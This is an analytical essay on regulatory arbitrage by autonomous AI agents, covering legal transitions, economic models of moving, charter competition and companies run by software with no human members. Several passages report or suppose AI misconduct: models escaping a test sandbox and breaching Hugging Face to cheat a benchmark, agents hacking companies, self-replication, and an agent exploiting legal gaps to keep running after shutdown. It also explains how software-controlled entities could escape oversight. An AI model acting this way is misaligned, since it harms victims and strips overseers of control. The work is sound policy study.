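# Regulatory arbitrage by autonomous AI agents when laws, governments and borders change

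## What regulatory arbitrage is and why changes of law matter

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies to it while its substance stays the same. Companies and banks have long practised it, usually with help from lawyers and accountants. AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction, could practise it too. Changes of law, government or borders would create opportunities for it because they can open gaps in the rules that take time to close.

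Facebook did something similar in 2018, without any AI agent. Ten years earlier, it had set up an Irish subsidiary and routed revenue from some advertisers outside North America through it. Irish corporate tax was low, but the subsidiary also came under EU regulation, as SBS News' *Facebook user terms limit EU privacy law* (2018) reported. Shortly before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a strict privacy law, took effect in May 2018, Facebook shifted responsibility for 1.5 billion users outside the United States, Canada and the EU from its Irish office to its American one. According to The Week's *Facebook ‘hides’ 1.5 billion users from privacy protection*, American law would then govern those users instead of Irish law.

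Facebook replied that it applied "the same privacy protections everywhere", and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said it would follow the European law "in spirit" around the world. Even if both statements were true, the change mattered, because a user in Brazil or India who thought the company had broken its word could no longer rely on European law to hold it to account.

In legal terms, Facebook moved its users from one jurisdiction to another. A jurisdiction is a state's power to make and enforce rules, and also the territory or persons that power covers. The arrival of the GDPR was a legal transition, meaning a change in the rules that apply or in who enforces them. The transition window is the time from when a gap in the rules opens until it closes. The EU adopted the GDPR two years before it took effect, so companies had two years to rearrange their contracts.

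### Between law-breaking and compliance

The usual definition comes from the tax scholar Victor Fleischer. His 2010 article *Regulatory Arbitrage* defines the practice as exploiting a mismatch between a deal's economic substance and its legal treatment. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) repeats Fleischer's example of a company that would keep its managers in check most cheaply by registering in Delaware, but registers in Bermuda to save tax. The business is the same in either place, and the choice is rational as long as the tax saved exceeds the added cost of the arrangement.

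Bermuda is a case of jurisdictional arbitrage, which relies on a difference between two places. Pollman also describes categorical arbitrage, which relies on a difference between two legal labels and can happen without anyone crossing a border. For example, the internet radio company Pandora bought a terrestrial radio station so that it would count as a mixed business and pay lower music royalties.

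Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, give a workable test for distinguishing regulatory arbitrage from plain law-breaking. They count conduct as "avoision", an older term for the ground between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion, if it complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to the law's intent, and brings more benefit than complying fully would. Tax fraud fails the test because it breaks the letter of the law. Buying a safety audit that a statute requires also fails, because the audit is what the legislators wanted. Giving up the regulated activity altogether is not arbitrage either, because it changes the substance of what the firm does.

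Yew and colleagues apply the test to the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to the figures they cite, bringing some systems into compliance could cost as much as €400,000, while open violation risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Firms therefore have a reason to seek a middle ground, a reading of the Act that lets them avoid both the compliance cost and the fine.

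Frank Partnoy thinks scholars should stop describing regulatory arbitrage as "perfectly legal", as some have done. His article *The Law of Two Prices* (2019) says arbitrage depends on a gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment, much as Fleischer does. The article's abstract in The Georgetown Law Journal adds that scholars should ask whether the decision-makers reasonably believed their transaction deserved the favourable treatment. This is much harder to establish for an AI agent than for a board of directors, which leaves minutes and emails behind. It is also unclear whether the belief that counts is the agent's or that of its principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* raises the possibility that laws which depend on a state of mind will need new doctrines for AI agents.

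### Why an activity can fall under two laws or none

A state usually bases its claim to regulate something on one of three grounds. The first is territory, meaning that the act, person or property is inside its borders. The second is nationality, which for a company generally means where it is registered. The third is effects, meaning that something done abroad has consequences inside the state.

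States traditionally regulated what was within their borders and, in relatively exceptional cases, their own nationals abroad, according to a 2006 text by the UN's International Law Commission, reprinted in the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014). The commission attributes the growth of broader claims of jurisdiction largely to the movement of people and the rising number of multinational corporations, among other causes. *Private International Law Perspective* recounts how an "effects" test also replaced territory as the measure of how far American competition and securities laws reach. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are established, and to systems whose outputs people use in the EU.

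Each state chooses its own grounds for regulating, so the claims of different states can overlap or leave gaps. Suppose a company is registered in country A, has its servers in country B and sells to customers in country C. If A regulates its own companies everywhere, B regulates whatever happens on its soil and C regulates whatever affects its residents, the company is subject to three sets of rules, which may conflict. If instead A regulates only what happens on its soil, B only companies registered there and C only sellers with an office there, none of the three regulates the company, even though its conduct is the same. In an abstract reproduced in *Riles on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2013), the legal scholar Annelise Riles treats both outcomes as one classical puzzle of international law.

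A company that leaves one jurisdiction can therefore become subject to another. In Vice's *Facebook just took data protections away from 1.5 billion users*, the technology policy researcher Michael Veale predicted that this would happen to Facebook. He argued that countries such as Australia and New Zealand had held back from suing while strict Irish law covered their residents, and would now bring cases in their own courts.

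A legislature can extend a statute to conduct abroad with a single clause, but the inspectors and police who enforce it mostly cannot act outside the country. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) contrasts large corporations, which move across borders easily, with law enforcement that is "fragmented across numerous small and under-resourced actors". An activity may therefore continue even though it is illegal in several countries.

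### Four kinds of legal transition

Many legal differences between jurisdictions last for years, which gives legislators and regulators time to find them. During a transition these differences change, and well-advised companies change their arrangements in response. Pollman notes that when Irish officials cracked down on Apple's tax structure, the company took its strategy to Jersey in the Channel Islands. Four kinds of transition matter here, and each creates a different uncertainty.

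With a new statute, the rule itself is uncertain, both in what it will require and when it will apply. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with its duties phased in over about three years. In 2026, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many statutes also contain grandfathering provisions, which give a legal advantage to whatever existed before the new rule by letting it continue under the old one, either temporarily or permanently.

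A change of government makes enforcement uncertain. New leaders can drop cases or replace the staff who brought them without changing the law's text, and rules based on executive orders can disappear within days. US President Joe Biden's AI measures were largely gone soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to the International Bar Association's September 2026 article *Artificial intelligence*.

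When a territory secedes, one state replaces another in responsibility for it, which is called state succession. It then becomes uncertain who holds the company register, the licences, the court files and the evidence in open investigations. Britain's departure from the EU, though not a secession from a state, shows how a new border reopens a settled choice of law. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Facebook's UK users shift from remit of Dublin HQ* (2020), Facebook announced in December 2020 that it would move its British users from the Irish subsidiary to the American parent, and Google had announced a similar change that February. British privacy law still mirrored the GDPR at the time, despite the new border.

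Finally, a new charter is a grant that lets a zone or registry run its own law inside or alongside an existing state. It makes it uncertain who the responsible person is, especially when the charter admits companies that are directed by software and controlled by no human. The first AI-run companies of 2026 have made that possibility less theoretical.

Real events mix these types. A seceding region usually gets a new government and soon afterwards new statutes, so the rule, the enforcer and the records can all be in doubt at once.

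### How an AI agent might differ from a firm

Firms use these gaps less than we might expect, given how common they are. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) lists Fleischer's constraints: legal limits, transaction costs, and professional, ethical and political constraints. Pollman adds public disapproval and the bundling of laws with other things. A company can't choose a country for its tax law alone when its investors, engineers and executives have preferences about location. Several of these constraints act on people, whereas an AI agent has no professional licence to lose or family to relocate. It would still face transaction costs and need somebody to do business with.

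Four claimed differences between agents and firms recur in the literature, each based partly on observation and partly on expectation.

The best-supported claim is that AI agents could make legal search cheap. Fleischer's abstract, in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), describes the people who game the system as "rich, sophisticated, well-advised, and politically connected". Good advice costs money, and an agent could supply it for very little. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) observed trained models finding loopholes in simulated regulations without being told to look for any. The expectation that models would do equally well against real law during a transition goes beyond this evidence. Regulators can use the same tools. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), for example, discusses AI that helps identify tax evasion.

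AI agents have been observed to read and draft quickly, and can compare two long statutes in minutes. It is less certain that this speed gives them a legal advantage, because registries, banks and courts work at their own pace. An agent that finds a gap in the law may still wait weeks for a certificate. The advantage would be largest where every step is electronic and the transition period is short.

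An agent may also exist as copies in several places at once. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, describes tests in which models broke into other machines and installed working copies there, and a copy could repeat the process. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) forecasts that agents that move between computing providers and countries will weaken any rule that depends on a location or a registered entity. Courts would have to decide whether ten copies in ten countries are one actor or ten, and the Institute for Law & AI suggests that this too may call for new doctrine.

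Last, an agent has no body to imprison and, under present law, no assets of its own to seize. It is unsettled who is liable in its place. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, while experts warned that American law might not cover rogue agents at all. That December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. The state can still act against today's agents because they run on somebody's servers and typically spend money through somebody's account. *Algorithmic A-Legality* warns that agents running on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single operator controls, could hide their operations from governments, but even those agents need hardware somewhere.

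### Three actors and the record so far

Talk of "AI exploiting loopholes" runs together three actors, and they differ in who chose the goal and who chose the method.

When a firm uses AI to find gaps in the law, people still make the decisions. The AI does research that a law firm might have done, and the responsible person is easy to name. *AI regulation* models such a firm as a player in a game with a government. The government regulates, the firm either adapts its product or turns to arbitrage, and the government then either tolerates the arbitrage or extends its rules across borders. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026) also describes firms when it compares AI developers to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. There is plenty of evidence of arbitrage by firms in general, but in mid-2025 Yew and colleagues found little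 documentation of such conduct relating to the EU AI Act and relied partly on precedents from other fields.

An agent that acts for its owner is a different case, because the owner sets the goal, such as lower costs, and the agent picks the method. The owner may never learn that the saving came from a gap in the law. Much of what economists and lawyers know about firms still applies, since the motive is the same and the only change is that an agent does work people used to do.

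The remaining actor is an agent that uses a gap to pursue a goal no person gave it, such as staying in operation after its owner decides to shut it down. Evidence about firms is a much weaker guide to this case, because firms arbitrage when it pays their owners, and nobody knows what such an agent would be trying to gain.

As of early December 2026, there is no known documented case of an AI agent exploiting a change of government or a secession on its own initiative. The nearest incidents were break-ins, which fail the first part of Yew and colleagues' test. According to the International Bar Association's article, in July 2026 OpenAI models under test used a software vulnerability to get out of their closed environment and entered the internal systems of the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on a benchmark. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had hacked companies after receiving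 internet access by mistake during tests. It is also doubtful how far the models acted on their own initiative, since people had set the benchmark they were trying to pass. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) rejects the description of the Hugging Face breach as AI going rogue and blames self-serving hype for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

The lack of a case is only modestly reassuring. Unlike a break-in, which leaves a victim who may report it, successful arbitrage leaves a valid filing in a company register. The clerk who receives the filing has little reason to ask whether a person or an agent thought of it.

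## Economic theory: when it pays to move or to wait

No case of an AI agent exploiting a legal transition has been documented, so any estimate of when one would do so has to start from incentives. Economists have studied for decades how firms and investors respond to changes in law, and much of their reasoning can be written as one line of arithmetic.

### A model of the decision

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A planner, which could be a firm or an AI agent, faces a strict rule where it is and could move its activity to a place with a lighter one. Moving pays if

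bT − m − pL > 0

where b is the monthly gain from the lighter rule, T is the length of the transition window in months, m is the cost of moving, p is the chance that a later law reaches back to penalise those who moved, and L is the loss if it does.

In the first row of the table, with all amounts in thousands of dollars, a firm would gain b = 10 a month for T = 6 months under the lighter rule, or 60 in total. Lawyers, filings and new contracts would cost m = 40. The firm would also face a p = 0.2 chance of a penalty of L = 200, an expected loss of 40. The net result is 60 − 40 − 40 = −20, so the firm stays where it is. Each later row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

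| Case | Gain (bT) | Cost of moving (m) | Expected penalty (pL) | Result | Break-even window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 40 | 40 | −20 | 8 months |
| Software cuts the cost of moving to 5 | 60 | 5 | 40 | +15 | 4.5 months |
| The chance of a penalty rises to 0.3 | 60 | 5 | 60 | −5 | 6.5 months |
| The mover has only 20 to lose | 60 | 5 | 6 | +49 | 1.1 months |

The law is the same in the second row, but the planner moves because software now does most of the work that lawyers did. Raising the chance of a penalty from 0.2 to 0.3 is enough to keep it at home again.

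A moving cost of 5 is plausible for some kinds of law. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place where a company is registered governs its internal affairs, wherever it operates. Open Casebook's *Choice of Law* points out that a company can therefore leave a state's corporate law by reincorporating elsewhere, without moving any people or assets. But the doctrine mainly covers relations between shareholders and managers. Escaping a tax or safety rule can require moving people or assets, which makes m much higher.

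The formula also leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose a bill due in one month will show whether the later law applies retroactively. In the second row, moving at once is worth 15. A planner that waits gives up a month's gain but moves only if the news is good, which is worth 0.8 × (50 − 5), or 36. Even in the third row, where moving at once loses 5, waiting is worth 31.5. Waiting is more attractive to a planner that can move quickly, because one that needs only a day to file has little reason to commit early. If nobody leaves in the first weeks of a transition, a regulator therefore has little assurance that nobody will leave later.

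### Movers with little to lose

The last row of the table is a version of the judgment-proof problem, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they cannot pay more than they have. They therefore take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. They also have less reason to buy insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards the $70,000 they would never have had to pay.

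Shavell finds the problem less severe under a negligence rule, where taking proper care removes liability altogether, than under strict liability, where it only makes an accident less likely. This suggests that a clear safe harbour may influence a mover with few assets more than a larger fine would.

In the model, a cap on L also limits what legislators can achieve by raising p. If the mover has 200 to lose, they can deter it by raising p above 0.275. If it has only 20 to lose, even a certain penalty leaves it with a gain of 60 − 5 − 20 = 35, so no value of p is high enough. Shortening the window or making the move more expensive would still deter it.

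How much a mover can lose depends on who is moving. If a firm moves, or an agent moves on behalf of an owner whom courts can reach, L stays near 200. It falls towards 20 when the owner hides behind a thinly funded company, or when there is no owner. The authorities may also be able to have an agent's servers switched off, which an agent trying to stay in operation could count as worse than any fine. In Shavell's model, injurers can lose only wealth, so the last row probably overstates how free such an agent would be.

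Two standard remedies are minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements may shut out people with few assets whose activity would have been worthwhile. Insurance improves behaviour when the insurer can observe how much care the insured takes, but can worsen it otherwise. Insurance could therefore reduce care if the insurer can't inspect what an agent does from day to day.

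### How expected relief changes behaviour before a reform

Governments often soften a new law for people who arranged their affairs under the old one. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like other uncertainty, which we normally leave to markets.

Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, explains the argument with floods. If the government compensates flood victims, people build too much on flood plains because they keep the profits from dry years while the government covers their flood losses. Relief from legal change has the same effect. A manufacturer that expects compensation or grandfathering if its product turns out to be harmful will invest too much in that product beforehand. The expectation of relief causes this overinvestment, so it occurs even if the promise of relief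 doesn't affect which reforms pass.

Kaplow thinks it is sometimes efficient for a law to apply retroactively. If a product was always dangerous and the regulator has only just found out, a penalty for past sales gives producers a reason to look for harm and take all of it into account from the start. If the harm is new, for example because the product interferes with a technology that did not exist before, a retroactive penalty would only discourage production that was harmless at the time.

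For a hazardous product, Kaplow ranks compensation as the least bad form of relief, because production at least stops. Grandfathering lets existing producers continue, and they may even gain, since the ban keeps out new competitors. Delaying the ban is worse still for the same amount of relief, because newcomers may hurry to qualify for the old rule before the new one takes effect.

Grandfathering can reverse the decision in the model. If everyone who moves during the six-month window may keep the lighter rule for another year, T rises from 6 to 18 and the starting case goes from −20 to +100. A firm that would have stayed now has a strong reason to move before the window closes.

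Other scholars have disputed parts of this. Jill Fisch argued that people who rely on long-settled law deserve protection when it changes. Kaplow replies that such law is hard to identify, and that it is no longer settled by the time it changes, because reform becomes more likely beforehand. Michael Graetz and others argued that refusing relief saves the government little, because investors who know a subsidy may end will demand a bigger one at the outset. Kaplow answers that refusing relief should change how much people invest, and that revenue is the wrong measure of its effect.

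In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, Shavell argues that people who complied with an old rule have already produced some social benefit. If the extra benefit of meeting the new rule is smaller than the cost of adapting, it is better to let them carry on as before. This argument for grandfathering is strong for a factory with expensive equipment, but much weaker for an AI agent that can adapt to a new rule in an afternoon.

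Kaplow himself acknowledges that most of his analysis assumes the reform is a good one, which is the objection I expect a sceptic to press hardest.

If a new government bans something useful, discouraging investment in it beforehand does harm, and relief that weakens the ban does good. The assumption that a ban targets something harmful is least safe after a revolution or a contested secession, when people may also have no idea what relief to expect.

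### The game between regulator and company

The model so far assumes that the law changes regardless of what companies do. *AI regulation*, by Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold, instead uses a three-step game in which legal change is partly a response to companies' actions.

A government that decides to regulate a technology normally starts with conduct inside its own borders, where it has staff, information and a monopoly on force.

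Second, companies comply, withdraw from the market or evade. The article uses "evasion" to mean moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to serve customers in the first, which covers much of what others call regulatory arbitrage. How easily a company can evade depends on the product. A government can seize cars at a port but has more trouble blocking an online casino. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence. It thereby avoided liability under European copyright law, even though Europeans could use the service.

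Third, the government either tolerates the evasion or responds, sometimes by extending its law abroad. After an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give emails stored in Europe to the FBI, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018. American companies served with a warrant must now hand over data wherever they store it.

The game has four possible outcomes:

- **No regulation:** the government thinks the harm is small, or that policing evasion would cost too much.
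- **Compliance:** companies find evasion too expensive, or expect the government to defeat it.
- **Successful evasion:** some companies get away with it while others comply, and the government accepts the mixture.
- **Exit:** companies leave the market because they can neither comply at an acceptable cost nor evade.

When companies choose at the second step, they take the third into account. In the second row of the table, a planner that expects the government to close the gap after two months instead of six would get 20 − 5 − 40 = −25 from moving, so it stays. This is part of the article's explanation for why evasion seems "relatively rare", even among firms with digital products, though how often firms move is an empirical question.

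The article then adds other governments to its analysis, some of which benefit from evasion. A gap in the law is harder to close when another state earns money from it. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, gained jobs and exports, and left other EU countries with much of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives.

For AI, the article predicts fragmented rules with occasional bursts of cooperation, so differences between jurisdictions would persist. In a summary for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold say President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI may be an invitation for companies to move operations to the United States. The EU AI Act reaches abroad but may still leave a gap. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying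 with EU copyright law, but it is unsettled whether that law covers training done outside the EU.

The game fits a firm, or an agent working for one, because both try to keep their customers. A government's threat to shut them out of its market is therefore serious. An agent with its own goal might need no customers in that country, and would then lose very little by leaving.

### Does competition between jurisdictions improve the law?

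The legal gaps in these models exist because laws differ between jurisdictions, and some economists think those differences are good. Charles Tiebout made the classic argument in 1956, when he described local governments as competing for residents. In his account, people move to the place whose mix of taxes and services suits them, so several governments can satisfy more people than one could.

Roberta Romano applies this reasoning to charter competition, in which jurisdictions compete for company registrations by offering attractive law. In *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (2014), she argues that competition has produced corporate codes broadly in line with what investors want. Delaware, the market leader, earned an average of 17% of its tax revenue from incorporations between 1966 and 2000, so it has good reason to keep its law up to date.

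William Cary argued in 1974 that because managers choose where to incorporate, states compete to please them at shareholders' expense, in a "race for the bottom". Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that if managers chose bad law, their company's share price would fall, its capital would become more expensive, and they would lose their jobs through bankruptcy or a hostile takeover.

Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar later questioned whether states compete, since few try to copy Delaware's specialised court or high fees. Romano answers that other states compete defensively, revising their codes to keep the companies they have. Lynn LoPucki agrees with Romano that states compete but disagrees about the effect. In *Corporate Charter Competition*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, LoPucki describes a system "capable of generating only one result: deregulation". A company can incorporate in any state and do business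 in all of them under that state's corporate law, so voters who want stricter rules can't impose them on companies incorporated elsewhere.

Much of this debate concerns shareholders, but Romano's defence also depends on no one else being significantly harmed. Lucian Bebchuk argued that states competing for incorporations have an incentive to ignore third parties. For example, *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) finds that Nevada and the Cayman Islands have effectively eliminated directors' duty to monitor and prevent lawbreaking by their companies. When Twitter moved from Delaware to Nevada in 2023, its shareholders lost most of their ability to hold directors accountable for breaches of privacy law. Prosecutors and regulators can still pursue the company itself, so weaker duties need not lead to more lawbreaking.

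Charter competition over AI-run companies would lack both of the safeguards that its defenders rely on. The costs would not stay inside the company, because most of the people an unsupervised agent might harm are neither its shareholders nor its managers. Winter's argument also depends on investors being able to sell their shares, and a company without outside investors has no share price to fall. Cary and LoPucki are therefore more convincing here than they are on ordinary public companies, where Romano has considerable evidence for charter competition.

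### Threats to leave

Companies also talk about moving when they want to stop a rule from passing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI firms and officials use the fear of losing a technological race to block safety rules. One of Abiri's examples is a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the EU if its regulations proved too burdensome. *AI regulation* adds that technology companies cited the innovation race to press California's governor into vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024.

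Threatening to leave costs a company almost nothing, and the threat can succeed without anyone paying the cost of moving, m. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask whether the move would be profitable after accounting for m and the chance of a later penalty. They should also ask what kind of departure the company means. Apple and Meta withheld some AI models from Europe, citing regulatory uncertainty. That deprives Europeans of a product, but it is not arbitrage, because the companies were not serving those customers from somewhere with lighter rules.

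Abiri goes further and claims that investment flows towards regulated markets. Some of the support comes from research on environmental regulation, including a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since a steelworks is far harder to move than an AI model or a company registration. If software keeps lowering the cost of moving, threats to relocate that were once mostly bluff will become more credible.

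### From "it would pay" to "an agent would do it"

LoPucki's earlier article *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) predicts that companies controlled by algorithms will be "criminally inclined". A positive number in the model isn't enough to conclude that they will be, or even that an agent would take up lawful arbitrage, because at least three further conditions have to hold.

An agent has a reason to seek a lighter rule only if the rule serves one of its goals. A firm's goal is profit, and an owner can give an agent a goal by telling it to cut costs. An agent acting for itself would need a goal that lasts. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that governing AI agents directly requires sorting them into persistent units with stable, coherent goals, which is difficult when many systems work together. In its opening scenario, a homeowner's AI systems improve the internet connection by breaking into other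 people's networks, including a defence contractor's. Nobody asked them to break in, and it is hard to say which system, if any, had that goal.

The agent also needs a long horizon. In the second row of the table, the planner pays 5 at once and earns 10 a month, so an agent whose task ends in two weeks only breaks even, before any penalty. Preparing for a law that is still a year away requires a longer horizon. But a short horizon can also lead an agent to move. In the third row, a planner that considers the whole window stays, because moving would lose it 5. One that looks only a month ahead misses the later penalty, expects a gain of 5 and moves.

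Finally, the agent must not have a trained respect for law that outweighs the gain. Developers can train models to refuse illegal acts. Law-following AI would go further, as it is designed to refuse such acts even when its principal orders them. Such training would rule out the break-in in the scenario above. It might do little to prevent regulatory arbitrage, because an agent trained only to avoid illegal acts could still make a move that complies with the letter of every rule.

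## Legal analysis: companies controlled by software

Coming under a lighter rule often means registering something, and a program can't register in its own name. American agency law treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", according to a passage quoted in Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017). But a company can own property, sign contracts and sue. Since 2014 legal scholars have debated whether software could use those powers by controlling a company with no human behind it.

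A firm that uses AI has little need for such an arrangement, and neither does an agent that works for an owner, because the owner's company can sign for it. The argument matters for an agent pursuing a goal no person gave it, and for a founder who wants to launch software without being responsible for what it does.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, based the argument on the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business. Its owners, called members, govern it through an operating agreement, a private contract in which they can arrange control almost any way they like.

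Bayern starts from the idea that a contract can give legal force to whatever a program does. Bayern, Burri and colleagues call this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle" in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*. Businesses already rely on a mild version of it. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, by Bayern, gives the example of business owners whose pay depends on a formula so complex that no human follows the details. The result still binds them because their agreement says it does. Similarly, an operating agreement could say that the company will buy, sell or hire whenever a program's output calls for it.

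The program isn't yet independent, because the members can amend the agreement whenever they like. Bayern therefore considers a company whose last member has left. More than twenty states base their LLC law on a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads the 90 days as a default that the operating agreement can override. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". If the agreement can set any period, it can set an indefinite one, and the company then continues with nobody entitled to overrule the software.

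Legislators had more ordinary purposes in mind when they allowed LLCs without members. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives the example of "shelf" companies, which lawyers create in advance and keep until a customer wants one. Virginia's statute lets an LLC form without members and sets no default time limit for finding some.

Matt Scherer, Bayern's most persistent critic, replied that New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Bayern answered that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute specifies when a company without members continues to exist. I think Bayern is right, because a definition that ruled out memberless companies would contradict the section that gives them 180 days.

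A company that can exist without members for 180 days can't necessarily do so permanently. German lawyers have debated memberless companies since 1915, and according to Bayern and colleagues, the prevailing opinion there is that such a company can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One German argument against permanence is that a company without members has no body that can make decisions. Bayern and colleagues observe that this argument is much weaker once software can make them.

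Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities*, the main reply to Bayern from those alarmed by the idea, calls the reading of both American statutes "questionable" but accepts a variant in which two companies are each other's only member. Each company then has the member the statute requires, but no human is behind either. Bayern also describes companies whose human members have no usable power, for example because any change needs the consent of nearly all of a thousand strangers. A court that required every company to have a member would not prevent either arrangement.

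The two scholars disagree more about the consequences. Bayern saw few drawbacks, since a human who controls a company can already let software make every decision. LoPucki replied that the state can imprison that human, and friends and colleagues can shame them, but neither can happen to a company that no human controls. LoPucki also expected some founders to want a company like this. A founder could give the software a general goal, such as the highest financial return, and surrender control. If the software later commits a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended it.

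### Dispersion: many legal forms to choose from

An algorithmic entity is a legal entity that software directs without human control. LoPucki adds that the person who wrote the software must no longer be able to modify it. Under that definition, a company whose owner leaves an AI agent alone for months isn't an algorithmic entity, because the owner could still step in.

LoPucki uses "dispersion" for the problem that software could control so many kinds of entity that a ban covering only one kind would achieve little. Bayern had thought ordinary corporations unsuitable because their directors must be human. LoPucki tested this by registering a Delaware corporation whose charter replaced the board of directors with another company as manager. Delaware accepted the charter and later an annual tax report that named no director, and it still listed the corporation as in good standing in August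 2017. This is stronger evidence of what a registry will accept than of what a court would uphold, and there was still a human, LoPucki, behind the company.

LoPucki then compared eight jurisdictions outside the United States, choosing in each the common type of company most open to control by software. They were the Cayman Islands, the Ras Al Khaimah free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, China, Germany, Japan, India and Switzerland. All eight required members or shareholders from the moment of formation, so Bayern's memberless company would not have worked in any of them. But in all eight the member could be another company. Five also required the company to designate natural persons to act for it:

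| Jurisdiction | Humans required | Their role | Could the owners replace them at will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Two designated partners | File documents and bear penalties | Yes |
| Japan | One representative | Carry out the duties of a member that is itself a company | Yes |
| Germany | One director | Act for the company | Yes |
| China | One director and one supervisor | The supervisor checks the accounts and oversees the director | No, supervisors served three-year terms |
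| Switzerland | One managing director | Manage the company, a duty the owners could not take away | Yes |

LoPucki thought most of these requirements were weak because they were meant to provide someone to hold accountable, without requiring that person to exercise judgement. India's designated partners, for instance, had to ensure that the partnership filed its documents, and were liable if it broke the statute. Software could hire people for such a role, tell them what to do and replace anyone who refused. There is already a market for compliant directors. LoPucki cites press reports of two people who were each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies.

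Switzerland and China differed because their laws gave the human duties that someone had to carry out. The owners of a Swiss company could not remove the managing director's duty to manage it, so a director who simply passed on a program's instructions would break the law. In China, the supervisor had to be someone other than the director and had a fixed term. The Chinese rule looks sturdier to me, because Swiss owners could still dismiss a director who took the duty seriously.

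The United Kingdom isn't among the five, although it required at least one human director. LoPucki explains that a company could also appoint other companies as directors, and these could outvote the human.

This analysis relies on statutes as they stood in about 2017, and LoPucki didn't test how foreign registrars or judges would react. LoPucki may also be too quick to dismiss nominees as a safeguard. The police can question even a director who obeys every instruction, and LoPucki reports elsewhere in the article that front men usually confess when investigators confront them. Requiring a human may therefore be more useful for exposing a company controlled by software than for restraining it.

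### Mobility: changing the law by changing the register

If one government banned such companies, they would have a reason to leave. LoPucki describes four ways for a company to change its place of registration. It can sell its assets to a new company registered elsewhere and then dissolve, or it can merge into a company registered elsewhere. Conversion turns it directly into a company of the new place, where the law treats it as the same company as before. Domestication, as Delaware and Nevada offer it to foreign companies, lets a company register in a second place while keeping its first registration, and it may later give up either.

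Six of the eight jurisdictions let companies both enter and leave by at least one of these methods. The other two, Japan and China, authorised none. LoPucki attributes this to their treating company law as a way to regulate foreign investment, while others treat it as a source of revenue or a way to attract capital.

Registering a company in a new place changes more than the name "internal affairs doctrine" suggests. LoPucki argues that the law of the place of registration also decides who may found a company, what the founder must disclose and whether a human has to take part in running it. Because these questions affect outsiders, LoPucki objects to the usual defence of the doctrine, and of the charter competition that depends on it, that company law concerns only shareholders and managers, who chose to be involved. For a company controlled by software, these are almost the only questions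 that matter, because it has no shareholders or managers who could come into conflict.

Because of the internal affairs doctrine, Bayern's argument requires only one state to accept a company run by software. If Virginia's courts did so, for example, other states would ordinarily apply Virginia law to questions about the company's internal control.

Some European countries have traditionally applied the real seat doctrine instead, which requires a company to register in the country where it has its administrative centre. A country that applies the doctrine may treat a company registered elsewhere as unincorporated. This makes it much harder for a company to choose which country's company law applies to it without moving its management. But the doctrine assumes that the management is in an identifiable place, which would be difficult to establish for a program running on servers in several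 countries.

In 1999 the European Court of Justice limited the doctrine's reach within the EU. Centros was registered in the United Kingdom but did no business there. It wanted to conduct all of its business through a branch in Denmark without having to meet Denmark's stricter rules on minimum share capital. The court held that Denmark could not refuse to register the branch, even though the arrangement was meant to avoid Danish company law. LoPucki concludes that a business in the EU can register in any member state and answer only to that state's company law.

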